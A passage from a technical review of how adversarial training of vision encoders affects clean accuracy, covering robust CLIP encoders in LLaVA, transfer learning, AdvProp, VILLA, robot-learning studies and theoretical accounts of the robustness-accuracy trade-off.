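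Malik and colleagues emphasize the lack of captions in training as an explanation. Before building any LLaVA models, they fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then used CLIP's text encoder to classify images through that map. Encoders trained only as ImageNet classifiers transferred poorly to other datasets. The test used weakly attacked images, so on its own it is limited evidence about clean accuracy, but the result is consistent with these encoders' features lacking much of what CLIP learned from captions. Robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. An encoder of CLIP's size that was adversarially trained on web captions from the start scores 39.0% on TextVQA.

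### Does reasoning suffer most, or fine detail?

Malik and colleagues conclude from the ViT-B/16 results that robustness learned from images alone does not transfer to "multimodal reasoning". If robust encoders mainly harm reasoning, accuracy should fall more on benchmarks that rely more on the language model. If they mainly lose fine visual detail, accuracy should fall more on benchmarks where the answer depends on small parts of the image, even when the question is simple.

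OK-VQA and VQAv2 are useful to compare because both ask about everyday photographs. OK-VQA requires more knowledge but often relies less on the encoder, and accuracy drops less on it than on VQAv2 with all three robust encoders. TextVQA questions are mostly about what is written in the image, which takes little thought once the words are legible, yet accuracy drops most on them with all three encoders. The difference between needing knowledge and relying on the encoder is clearest with Sim-CLIP4, which matches FARE4 on OK-VQA but scores six points lower on TextVQA.

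The captioning results are also evidence against the reasoning explanation. Describing a photograph in a sentence takes no inference, yet the relative drop is larger on Flickr30k than on OK-VQA or VQAv2 for every encoder. Captions are scored with CIDEr, a different kind of measure, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But CIDEr rewards distinctive words, so a model that recognizes a vial only as "an object" will score lower.

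The language prior could mask a larger loss on OK-VQA. If blind guessing on TextVQA earns nothing, the adjusted drop there for the ViT-B/16 is also 77%. The adjusted drop on OK-VQA would match that only if LLaVA could answer about 42% of OK-VQA questions without the image. The required figure is also about 42% for FARE4, which has smaller losses. Models without images average 25% or less on the most similar knowledge benchmarks with open answers, so the prior probably doesn't explain the whole difference between OK-VQA and TextVQA. However, OK-VQA answers may be easier to guess than answers on those benchmarks, and a question-only score for this LLaVA on OK-VQA would settle the question.

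In another experiment, Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP encoder frozen and attacked the images during the second stage of LLaVA's training, so the attacks affected only the language side. The model still worked on clean images, but its average accuracy on the four question sets fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried something similar and described the resulting model as completely crashed.

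| Benchmark | Ordinary CLIP | Same CLIP, language side trained under attack | Relative drop | Relative drop with robust ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 43.55 | 35.13 | 19% | 23% |
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 37.60 | 33% | 20% |
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 48.96 | 35% | 23% |
| TextVQA | 42.86 | 24.52 | 43% | 77% |

Here the encoder's features are as good as before, and the loss on TextVQA is only slightly larger than on VQAv2 or OK-VQA. The VQAv2 score is just six points above the old question-only network's. Attacks make ordinary CLIP's features almost useless, so the language model has probably learned to rely on them less. With a robust encoder, by contrast, the model loses nearly four times as large a share of its accuracy on questions about text as on questions about knowledge. One would expect this difference if the features had lost detail and the language model were working normally.

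The evidence that robust encoders lose more accuracy on fine detail still comes largely from one benchmark, TextVQA. It tests reading, which is only one kind of detail, and CLIP may have learned to read in ways that ImageNet fine-tuning is especially likely to erase. Scores on the separate parts of MME could show whether accuracy falls as much on other kinds of detail, but Wang and colleagues report only the total.

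### Does FARE leave reasoning intact?

Schlarmann and colleagues used ScienceQA to test whether LLaVA could still reason with a robust encoder. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.4% with FARE2 and to 62.3% with FARE4. They call these differences marginal and conclude that adversarial fine-tuning with FARE does not make the model worse at reasoning tasks.

Switching to a robust encoder leaves the language model unchanged, so it can still reason as well as before when it gets correct information about an image. ScienceQA is a poor test of whether the whole system can still reason from a picture, because seeing the picture raises LLaVA-1.5's score by only 4.6 points. FARE4 loses 2.2 points, about half of that benefit, and TeCoA4 loses 4.6 points, all of it.

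These shares are rough because the 4.6 points come from a different version of the test. Schlarmann and colleagues used about 10,000 questions, each with a written explanation of the relevant concept, and their score with CLIP is four points lower than on the other version. The explanation may make the image even less necessary. Schlarmann and colleagues don't report a score without images, so we can't tell whether a two-point loss is small, but with about 10,000 questions the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

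Wang and colleagues' ScienceQA results show a similar pattern. Their LLaVA scores 69.6% with CLIP, 67.6% with FARE4 and 65.3% with TeCoA4. LLaVA-1.5 scores 64.1% without images. With that as the baseline, FARE4 loses 36% of the accuracy that images add with CLIP, and TeCoA4 loses 78%, although CLIP's higher resolution may again account for some of this. The usual measure, which divides by CLIP's full score, gives drops of 3% and 6%.

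So neither the claim that FARE preserves reasoning nor the opposite claim has been proven. An adjusted drop of a third or a half would be in line with the losses on GQA and POPE. That suggests accuracy falls about as much on science questions that depend on the image as on other questions, and gives no reason to think it falls more.

### The tests that are missing

The main comparisons in Schlarmann et al., Wang et al. and Malik et al. leave out the benchmarks that would most directly test harder reasoning about images. They include no clean scores on MMMU's university exam questions, MathVista's math problems about figures, or questions about charts. They also leave out two tests of whether a model understands how the parts of a scene fit together. In Winoground, the model matches two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In SugarCrepe, it chooses between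 a correct caption and a slightly altered one. Both can test CLIP without a language model, which would rule out any effect of swapping encoders in LLaVA.

Some of these tests would be more useful than others. Models can answer about half of MMMU's questions without the images, so a damaged encoder might again look harmless. Ordinary CLIP does so badly on Winoground that a robust encoder would have little accuracy left to lose. Chart questions are more promising because the answers are hard to guess when the data is unfamiliar. But they require reading small print as well as making inferences, so a large loss could mean that the model had misread the labels.

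Errors in reading an image could easily be mistaken for errors in reasoning. Suppose a model reads the height of a bar correctly 90% of the time with CLIP and 80% of the time with a robust encoder. On questions about one bar, its accuracy shows a relative drop of 11%. On questions that require reading three bars, if the errors are independent, accuracy falls from 73% to 51%, a relative drop of 30%, even though the language model reasons perfectly in both cases. Reading errors alone would therefore cause a larger loss on multi-step questions. To show that robust encoders also damage reasoning, a study would have to find a larger loss than the reading errors predict, which requires asking both kinds of question about the same charts.

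## When does adversarial training help a later task, and when does it hurt?

Adversarial training sometimes raises clean accuracy, and in a few studies the gain is largest on the hardest test. Most of the gains come from training with weak attacks, keeping clean images in the training data, or training the model again without attacks on the new task. Most of the models that improved were not meant to withstand attacks. Robots whose networks had to withstand attacks usually performed their tasks worse.

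### Robust networks as a starting point

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one dataset, often ImageNet, for a task with fewer images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 other datasets. They tested each network with fixed features, training only a linear classifier on its outputs, and with full fine-tuning, continuing to train all of its weights. Both methods used clean images from the new dataset.

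All the networks were ResNets of various depths and widths. The attacks used in ImageNet training were limited in ℓ2 distance, and Salman and colleagues chose the best limit separately for each dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the best ordinary network and how many percentage points the best robust network added.

| Dataset | Ordinary, fixed features | Gain with robust network | Ordinary, full fine-tuning | Gain with robust network |
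|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | +21.1 | 86.2% | +3.0 |
| Caltech-256 (common objects) | 82.9% | +2.3 | 86.5% | +1.4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0% | +2.8 | 63.9% | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | +14.2 | 97.7% | +1.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3% | +0.1 | 76.1% | +0.9 |
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 90.0% | +2.5 | 94.9% | +0.8 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4% | +2.4 | 75.9% | +0.5 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 65.7% | +3.6 | 88.6% | +0.5 |
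| FGVC Aircraft | 38.5% | +5.7 | 86.2% | +0.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 44.5% | +6.8 | 91.4% | 0.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 91.9% | +0.2 | 94.4% | −0.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8% | +0.2 | 97.1% | −0.2 |

After full fine-tuning, the six datasets that require fine distinctions within one category (birds, dishes, aircraft, cars, pets and flowers) gain at most half a point of accuracy from adversarial training, though none loses any. The other six gain between 0.8 and 3.0 points. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference, since CIFAR-10 gains a full point from 97.7% and the bird dataset gains only half a point from 75.9%.

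With fixed features, adversarial training improves accuracy on cars and aircraft more than on any other dataset except the two CIFAR datasets. In CLIP, by contrast, TeCoA halved accuracy on cars. The CLIP encoders had no further training on cars, while even the linear classifier here learned from labelled photographs of them.

The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for the other datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual with this distance, a radius of 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph changes each colour value by about 2/255, and a radius of 0.3 changes each by about 0.2/255. Most of the gains therefore come from networks with very little robustness. Choosing the best radius for each dataset also limits how bad the results can look, because if robustness hurts accuracy on a task, the network chosen for it will have almost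 none.

Salman and colleagues suggest that tasks that depend on finer detail need a smaller radius. They imagine two classes that differ only by δ in the brightness of one pixel. An ordinary network can separate them however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes up to a radius ε can't if δ is less than ε. To test the idea, they shrank every dataset's images to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Changing the radius then had almost exactly the same effect on all the datasets as it does on the CIFAR datasets. They don't regard this as conclusive, and robust networks may simply handle blurry pictures better. That would also fit the slight gains that robust encoders showed on the blurred photographs in VizWiz.

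A robust network can be a better starting point for a later task even if it does much worse on ImageNet. Three architectures trained at a radius of 3 lost 15 to 20 points on ImageNet but gained 0.4 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 after retraining. The best robust starting points also improved results in detecting objects and outlining them individually. Salman and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions.

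These results may not carry over to transformers. Malik and colleagues put a robust ImageNet transformer into LLaVA and trained the rest of LLaVA on its features, but it was still far worse than CLIP at reading text. The architecture may not be the cause, though, because the transformer's training radius of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 6, far above the best values here, and CLIP is a much stronger baseline than an ordinary ImageNet network.

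### Mixing clean and attacked images

AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced, uses attacks as extra training data. Its loss for each image is the sum of a clean and an attacked term:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Earlier attempts to train on clean and attacked images together usually reduced clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, a common layer that rescales features using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Attacked images have different feature statistics from clean ones, so estimates from a mix of the two are wrong for both. AdvProp uses separate normalization layers for each kind of image and shares all the other weights. After training, it discards the layers for attacked images, so the finished network is no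 larger than an ordinary one.

The table shows results for EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the main comparison. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs with those of paintings, and ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as fog and noise.

| Test | Ordinary training | Clean and attacked images, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
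| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet-C, error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |

AdvProp adds 0.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 7.0 on the much harder ImageNet-A. With CLIP, ImageNet-A had the largest relative loss of any dataset, so accuracy on difficult photographs can rise or fall the most, depending on the training. AdvProp's large gain on ImageNet-A also requires a large network, since EfficientNet-B3 improved by only 0.1 points there and B0, the smallest network, by 0.4.

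The effect also depends on the model's architecture. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images with shared normalization helped EfficientNet-B7 but lowered the ImageNet accuracy of four ResNets by 1.4 to 3.2 points. AdvProp, which normalizes clean and attacked images separately, raised the same ResNets' accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

Part of AdvProp's advantage may come from extra computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) points out that the attacks greatly increase the computation needed for training. When it limited AdvProp to 15 passes through the data, to match the computation used in ordinary training, accuracy fell sharply, to 66.8%. Xie and colleagues also compare their networks on clean and naturally difficult images, not under attack, so their gains don't show that a network can be both robust and more accurate.

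Vision transformers can also gain from mixing, even though they usually have no batch normalization. Pyramid Adversarial Training, by Herrmann and colleagues, keeps the loss on clean images and builds each perturbation at several scales, from single pixels to whole blocks. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023), this method raised a transformer's accuracy by 0.62 points to 73.52%, with a perturbation radius of 6/255 and one attack step.

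The newer universal version uses one perturbation for all images and updates it with gradients that training already computes. It reached 74.87% with a radius of 8/255 and took 26.6 hours instead of 36.5. A shared perturbation is weaker than one designed for each image, so the larger radius doesn't mean a stronger attack. A different augmentation scheme brought the ordinary transformer to 79.84%, and the universal version added less than half a percentage point to that, so better ordinary training may provide much of the same benefit.

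### Perturbing features instead of pixels

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, report gains on questions about images, the kind of task on which robust encoders made LLaVA worse. Their method, VILLA, never changes a pixel. The models they used rely on a fixed object detector to turn regions of an image into features, and a transformer combines those features with the words of the question. VILLA attacks the inputs of that transformer. If v stands for the image features and w for the word embeddings, the loss is

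$$L(v, w) + \max_{\|\delta_v\| \leq \epsilon} L(v + \delta_v, w) + \max_{\|\delta_w\| \leq \epsilon} L(v, w + \delta_w) + \alpha R.$$

The first term keeps the unmodified inputs in training. The next two cover attacks on the image and on the words separately. R penalizes changes in the model's predicted probabilities under attack. Gan and colleagues used these attacks in the later part of pretraining and when fine-tuning the model for each task, typically with three attack steps.

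| Task | Ordinary training | VILLA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (questions about everyday photographs) | 74.0% | 74.9% | 0.9 |
| NLVR2 (whether a sentence is true of two photographs) | 80.0% | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| VCR (choosing an answer and the reason for it) | 62.8% | 65.7% | 2.9 |

These results are for the large version of UNITER, a leading model at the time. Another model, LXMERT, also improved on GQA's multi-step questions, from 60.3% to 61.1%, with VILLA used only during fine-tuning. VCR requires common sense about what people in a scene are doing, and Gan and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved most on VCR because the task is more complex. This is a guess based on three tasks of different kinds, but the results clearly don't show that adversarial training hurts reasoning most.

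VILLA's gains probably have little to do with better vision. In the smaller UNITER model, attacking only the words during training raised the VCR score from 57.3% to 59.7%, and attacking only the image features had the same effect. With LXMERT, VILLA lowered accuracy on the training questions but raised it on new ones, as one would expect if the attacks mainly prevent overfitting. VILLA doesn't change the object detector, so the detector loses no visual detail and becomes no more resistant to altered photographs.

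### Moving the objects

CLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders, with questions that often take several steps, such as counting the objects of one colour to the left of another object. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) trained an adversary to rearrange these scenes so that a model changes its answer. A program recomputes the correct answer for each new arrangement and rejects the arrangement if that answer has changed. Other checks keep the objects visible and within the usual boundaries.

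Such a move changes many pixels by a lot, so it has no radius in the usual sense, but it still fooled accurate models. When the adversary trained on sets of ten questions, the FiLM model's accuracy averaged 83.9%, compared with 96.2% on the original dataset. The strongest model, MDETR, averaged 93.7% instead of 99.7%. Questions about counts and whether an object exists were especially vulnerable.

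Mouselinos and colleagues then added rearranged scenes to the training of one model, a relation network. They report only marginal gains in robustness and a slight loss of accuracy on the original questions, but give no figures in their main account. This is the most direct test here of adversarial training on multi-step visual reasoning, and it suggests a small loss of accuracy. But training against this attack was too weak to make the model robust, so a more effective method might reduce accuracy further.

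In a further experiment, Mouselinos and colleagues listed every arrangement of two or three objects on a grid, and many arrangements of four. They trained models on part of each list and tested them on the rest. Models needed to train on a larger share of the arrangements when there were more objects and more varied questions. That could explain why the relation network learned so little from the rearranged scenes, since a few examples cover only a small part of what the adversary can do.

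### Robots that have to be robust

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), a wheeled robot follows a person who switches it on and off with gestures. One network recognizes the gestures in camera images, and another turns laser distance measurements into motor commands. Lechner and colleagues tested each network in seven real situations, such as driving out of a garage or down a narrow hallway.

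The gesture network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with its last few layers fine-tuned on 1,825 images using single-step attacks. Clean accuracy on held-out images fell from 98.4% with ordinary training to 92.8% with attacks of radius 1/255 and 71.9% at 2/255. Over the seven situations, the robot misread two gestures with ordinary training, two at the smaller radius and 18 at the larger one. Telling three gestures apart is easy by the standards of ImageNet, so accuracy can fall steeply even on an easy task. At 2/255 the network also classified only 32.5% of its attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing. A likely reason is that the frozen lower layers still passed the attacks on to the few layers being trained.

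For the laser network, safety rules replaced small perturbations. The network must never drive forward when an object is within 20 centimetres and none of the other measurements exceeds 3 metres (4 metres under the strictest rules). Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus an upper bound on the worst loss over all such inputs. When it succeeds, the network is formally guaranteed to follow the rules. Accuracy on ordinary measurements was 84.7% with ordinary training and fell to 76.8%, 73.4% and 53.2% under three increasingly strict sets of rules. The robot completed all seven situations with ordinary training, but five, four and none under the three sets of rules. However, adversarial inputs could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

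In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) asked whether newer techniques would change the earlier conclusion. They trained 456 models with combinations of larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also adds worst-case noise to the network's weights. For the gesture task, they trained every layer this time and tested on 459 new images from conditions like those the robot would meet.

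| Training radius | ResNet-50 | Small transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 93.5% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.1% | 84.6% | 89.9% |
| 2/255 | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| 4/255 | 68.6% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| 8/255 | 51.8% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| 8/255 with AWP | 41.4% | 66.6% | 88.9% |

These are clean accuracies, averaged over five training runs. The large transformer gains about four points at the two smallest radii, but its results vary by around three points between runs, so the gain is only suggestive. With AWP at 8/255, it reaches 88.9% clean accuracy and 89.7% under attack on the validation images. This is the best example here of a robust network that loses no clean accuracy compared with its ordinary version, though that version performed poorly. For clean accuracy alone, the small transformer is the best choice, at 94.1%. The figures near 41% match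 the accuracy of predicting "idle" for every image.

In the driving task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 drives in summer and winter conditions, which matched the training data. None of the networks adversarially trained at the larger radii drove safely. A larger convolutional network and a transformer handled strong attacks during training better than the baseline did, but no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night, which the training data didn't include. AdvProp had improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, so the effect of adversarial training on such images varies.

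Larger laser networks recovered a few points of accuracy, but no network with safety rules reached the 80% that the robot seemed to need in earlier trials. This is the main reason Lechner and colleagues still judge that the loss outweighs the gain. A robot meets ordinary inputs all the time, so a network too inaccurate on them to drive or recognize gestures is of little use even if no attack can fool it.

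They also write that the harm to clean accuracy outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude. That can't be literally true of the percentages, since at a radius of 4/255, ResNet-50 lost 25 points of clean accuracy on gestures and gained 75 points under attack. The claim makes more sense if it compares the harm with the gains from the newer techniques, which mostly recovered a few points of a much larger loss. How much the robustness is worth depends on how likely an attack is, which neither study estimates.

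### Which differences between the studies matter

The table sets out the main cases. Except for VILLA, the last column gives the range over the radii, networks or datasets tested.

| Case | Radius | What the attack changes | Clean inputs in the attacked stage's loss | Training for the final task | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust transfer, full fine-tuning | ℓ2, best for each dataset | Pixels | No | All weights, clean images | −0.2 to +3.0 |
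| AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 | 4/255 | Pixels | Yes | Same task | +0.7 on ImageNet, +7.0 on ImageNet-A |
| Universal pyramid training | 8/255, shared by all images | Pixels | Yes | Same task | +0.3 to +2.0 |
| VILLA, large model | Small, in feature space | Features and word embeddings | Yes | All weights of the transformer, with attacks | +0.9 on VQA, +2.9 on VCR |
| CLEVR | None | Object positions | Apparently | Same task | Slight loss |
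| Robot gestures, 2022, ResNet-50 | 1/255 to 8/255 | Pixels | No | All weights, with attacks | −7 to −42 |
| Robot laser network, 2021 | None | Distance measurements | Yes | Trained for this task | −8 to −32 |

The evidence isolates the radius best, because several studies vary it while holding the network and the task constant. Its effect depends on the size of the network. With AdvProp, raising the radius from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered EfficientNet-B0 from 77.6% to 77.1% on ImageNet, but raised B7 from 85.0% to 85.2%. (The stronger attacks also took more steps.)

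Xie and colleagues' results for EfficientNet-B3 nearly isolate the effect of clean images. At 4/255, training only on attacked images lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Mixing in clean images raised it to about 81.3%, and adding separate normalization raised it to 81.8%, so most of the recovery came from the clean images. Clean images don't guarantee recovery, though. The laser network kept ordinary data in its loss and still lost at least eight points, perhaps because its safety rules cover far more than small changes to each example.

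Retraining also helps if it uses clean images. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 on attacked images and then on clean ones, and it reached about 81.5% accuracy. B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above its ordinary version. The robots' gesture networks were also retrained for their task, but adversarially, and most of them lost accuracy. However, clean retraining may remove much of the robustness, so it mainly suits people who want the features and don't need the defence.

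None of these studies isolates the effect of attacking features rather than pixels, because VILLA has no version that attacks pixels. The closest comparison is with Malik and colleagues, whose LLaVA lost much of its clean accuracy when they attacked the images while training its language side. But small changes to pixels can greatly change an ordinary encoder's features, whereas VILLA limits the change in features directly. The attacks may therefore have differed mainly in strength, and a fair test would have to make both change the features by the same amount.

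## Does theory predict a larger loss on harder tasks?

Several theories predict that adversarially trained models lose more accuracy on harder tasks. Depending on the theory, a task is hard because few visual cues survive an attack, there are too few training images, or the network is too simple. None of the theorems covers recognizing car models or street signs, or answering questions about a scene, and researchers have tested most of the predictions only on easy datasets.

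### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a model small enough to check by hand. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

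The first number is a reliable feature. It agrees with the label with probability p, and a small perturbation can't change its sign. Each of the other numbers has a mean of η or −η, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. Since η is small, each of these weak features predicts the label only slightly better than chance. But their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so if η is 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

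Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, so that η is 0.03. An attacker with a radius of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The same attacker can only reduce the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any radius of at least 2η,

$$\text{clean accuracy} \geq 1 - \delta \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

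The proof compares attacked images from class −1 whose reliable feature is correct with clean images from class +1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The two kinds look the same, so a classifier that labels the attacked images correctly must get the clean ones wrong. The attacked images have probability p within their class and the clean ones have probability 1 − p within theirs, so each point of clean error allows at most p/(1 − p) points of robust accuracy. The ratio is smaller for the remaining images, so the bound still holds.

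If p is 0.95 and a classifier makes 1% clean errors, its robust accuracy is at most 0.95/0.05 × 1%, or 19%. With 4% clean errors the limit is 76%, and with 5% it is 95%. A classifier that looks only at the reliable feature reaches that last limit, with 95% accuracy both on clean images and under attack. Its clean accuracy is always p, so it loses more as p falls:

| p | Clean accuracy from the reliable feature alone | Highest possible robust accuracy at 99% clean accuracy |
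|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 1.5% |

An ordinary classifier stays above 99% in every row because it can use the weak features. Its accuracy therefore does not predict how much accuracy a robust classifier will lose, which fits CLIP's results on drawings and car models.

The model predicts a larger loss on a harder task if the task has fewer reliable cues. It seems plausible that fine distinctions have fewer, since two versions of a car may differ only in the grille, while a dog and a ship differ in their whole outline. But Tsipras and colleagues checked the model only on MNIST digits, with linear classifiers. The ordinary classifier used even weakly predictive pixels, and the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain threshold. They didn't estimate p for photographs, so the idea that p is lower for finer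 classes is still a guess.

### Questions that need several facts

The theorem concerns a single label, but a question about a scene may depend on several facts, like the earlier chart question that required reading three bars. As a more general illustration, suppose that a question needs k facts, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that one mistake spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the model answers correctly with probability p to the power k. With invented values of 0.99 for an ordinary encoder and 0.95 for a robust one, the loss grows quickly:

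| Facts needed | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 90.3% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 81.5% | 14.6 |
| 8 | 92.3% | 66.3% | 25.9 |

The independence assumption is the most likely to fail. If a photograph is dark, or the encoder has missed the main object, the model may get every fact about the image wrong. In the extreme case, all the errors fall on the same 5% of images, and the robust encoder scores 95% however many facts a question needs. A wrong fact also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, especially when the language model can guess.

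The loss did not grow as predicted in the best available test. Robust encoders lost about the same share of what the image contributed on GQA's multi-step questions as on VQAv2. Shared mistakes could explain this, or the extra steps in GQA questions may hardly depend on the image.

### Errors near the decision boundary

A more general way to describe the conflict comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

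$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across the decision boundary. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under twenty steps of PGD, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

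The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't imply that reducing one part must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reducing one does raise the other. Each image is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can change its answer on every image. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The most robust classifier's clean accuracy is therefore 50 points lower than that of the most accurate one.

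If the stripes are wider than 4ε, the perfectly accurate classifier also has the lowest possible robust error, so robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. In this example, robustness reduces clean accuracy only when the classes alternate on a scale close to the perturbation radius.

The split also led to the TRADES training method, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big].$$

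The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any change in the network's prediction f within the radius, whether or not the prediction was correct. Raising the weight 1/λ gives more robustness and less clean accuracy:

| Weight 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
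| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Over this range, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point on MNIST and by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST loses less because it is an easier task. The radius can't explain the difference, because it was about three times as large on MNIST. But MNIST's black-and-white digits are also unusually easy to defend, for reasons largely unrelated to how hard they are to recognize.

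### How far apart are the classes?

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate, even when an attacker can move each image by any distance less than r. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by constructing one. It measures an image's distance to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. The attack changes each distance by less than r, so the correct class remains the closest.

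Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest training image with a different label. The table lists the smallest distance in each dataset, converted to the 0 to 255 scale. Restricted ImageNet is the version of ImageNet with a few broad animal groups.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Separation needed | Smallest separation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 51 | 188 |
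| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 16 | 54 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 2.6 | 46 |

All four datasets meet the condition once a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these tasks. The model of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the condition because its normal distributions overlap, and its theorem assumes an attacker strong enough to move each weak feature's mean to that of the other class.

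The separation measurements did not cover car models, flower species or text in photographs, and Restricted ImageNet is much coarser than the full dataset. Measuring separation on those tasks in the same way might not help much, because the ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is their difference at the single value where they differ most. Two photographs would almost certainly differ by more than 16 somewhere, whether they showed different cars or the same one. The more relevant distance is between one photograph and a version of it in which only the grille has changed, and datasets rarely contain such pairs.

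By this measure, sharp text should be easy to defend. Turning a black 3 into an 8 on a white sign changes some pixel values by 200 or more, while the attacker can change each value by at most 4. Faint or blurred lettering could differ by much less. Class separation therefore gives no reason to expect an unavoidable loss on legible text, even though robust encoders hurt LLaVA most on TextVQA. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that when two images of different classes are very close, a classifier with no training errors must change its output steeply between them, so small changes there have large effects.

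A dataset that passes this test can still be hard to learn robustly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for one family of tasks, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists, and a simple learning algorithm always finds one with 100% clean accuracy. Yet no learning algorithm averages 51% robust accuracy on these tasks, because the training data doesn't contain enough information about the robust solution.

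Yang and colleagues' networks seem to have a similar problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On new images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network reached 93.8% on new clean images, so the ten-point loss appeared almost entirely on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust network's clean accuracy by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. It worked better on SVHN, where a method that combines clean and attacked losses reached 95.2% with dropout, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network.

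### Too few examples

Robust learning can require much more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose images are lists of d numbers, normally distributed around opposite means. They set the amount of noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness at radius ε, they proved that the number of examples n must satisfy roughly

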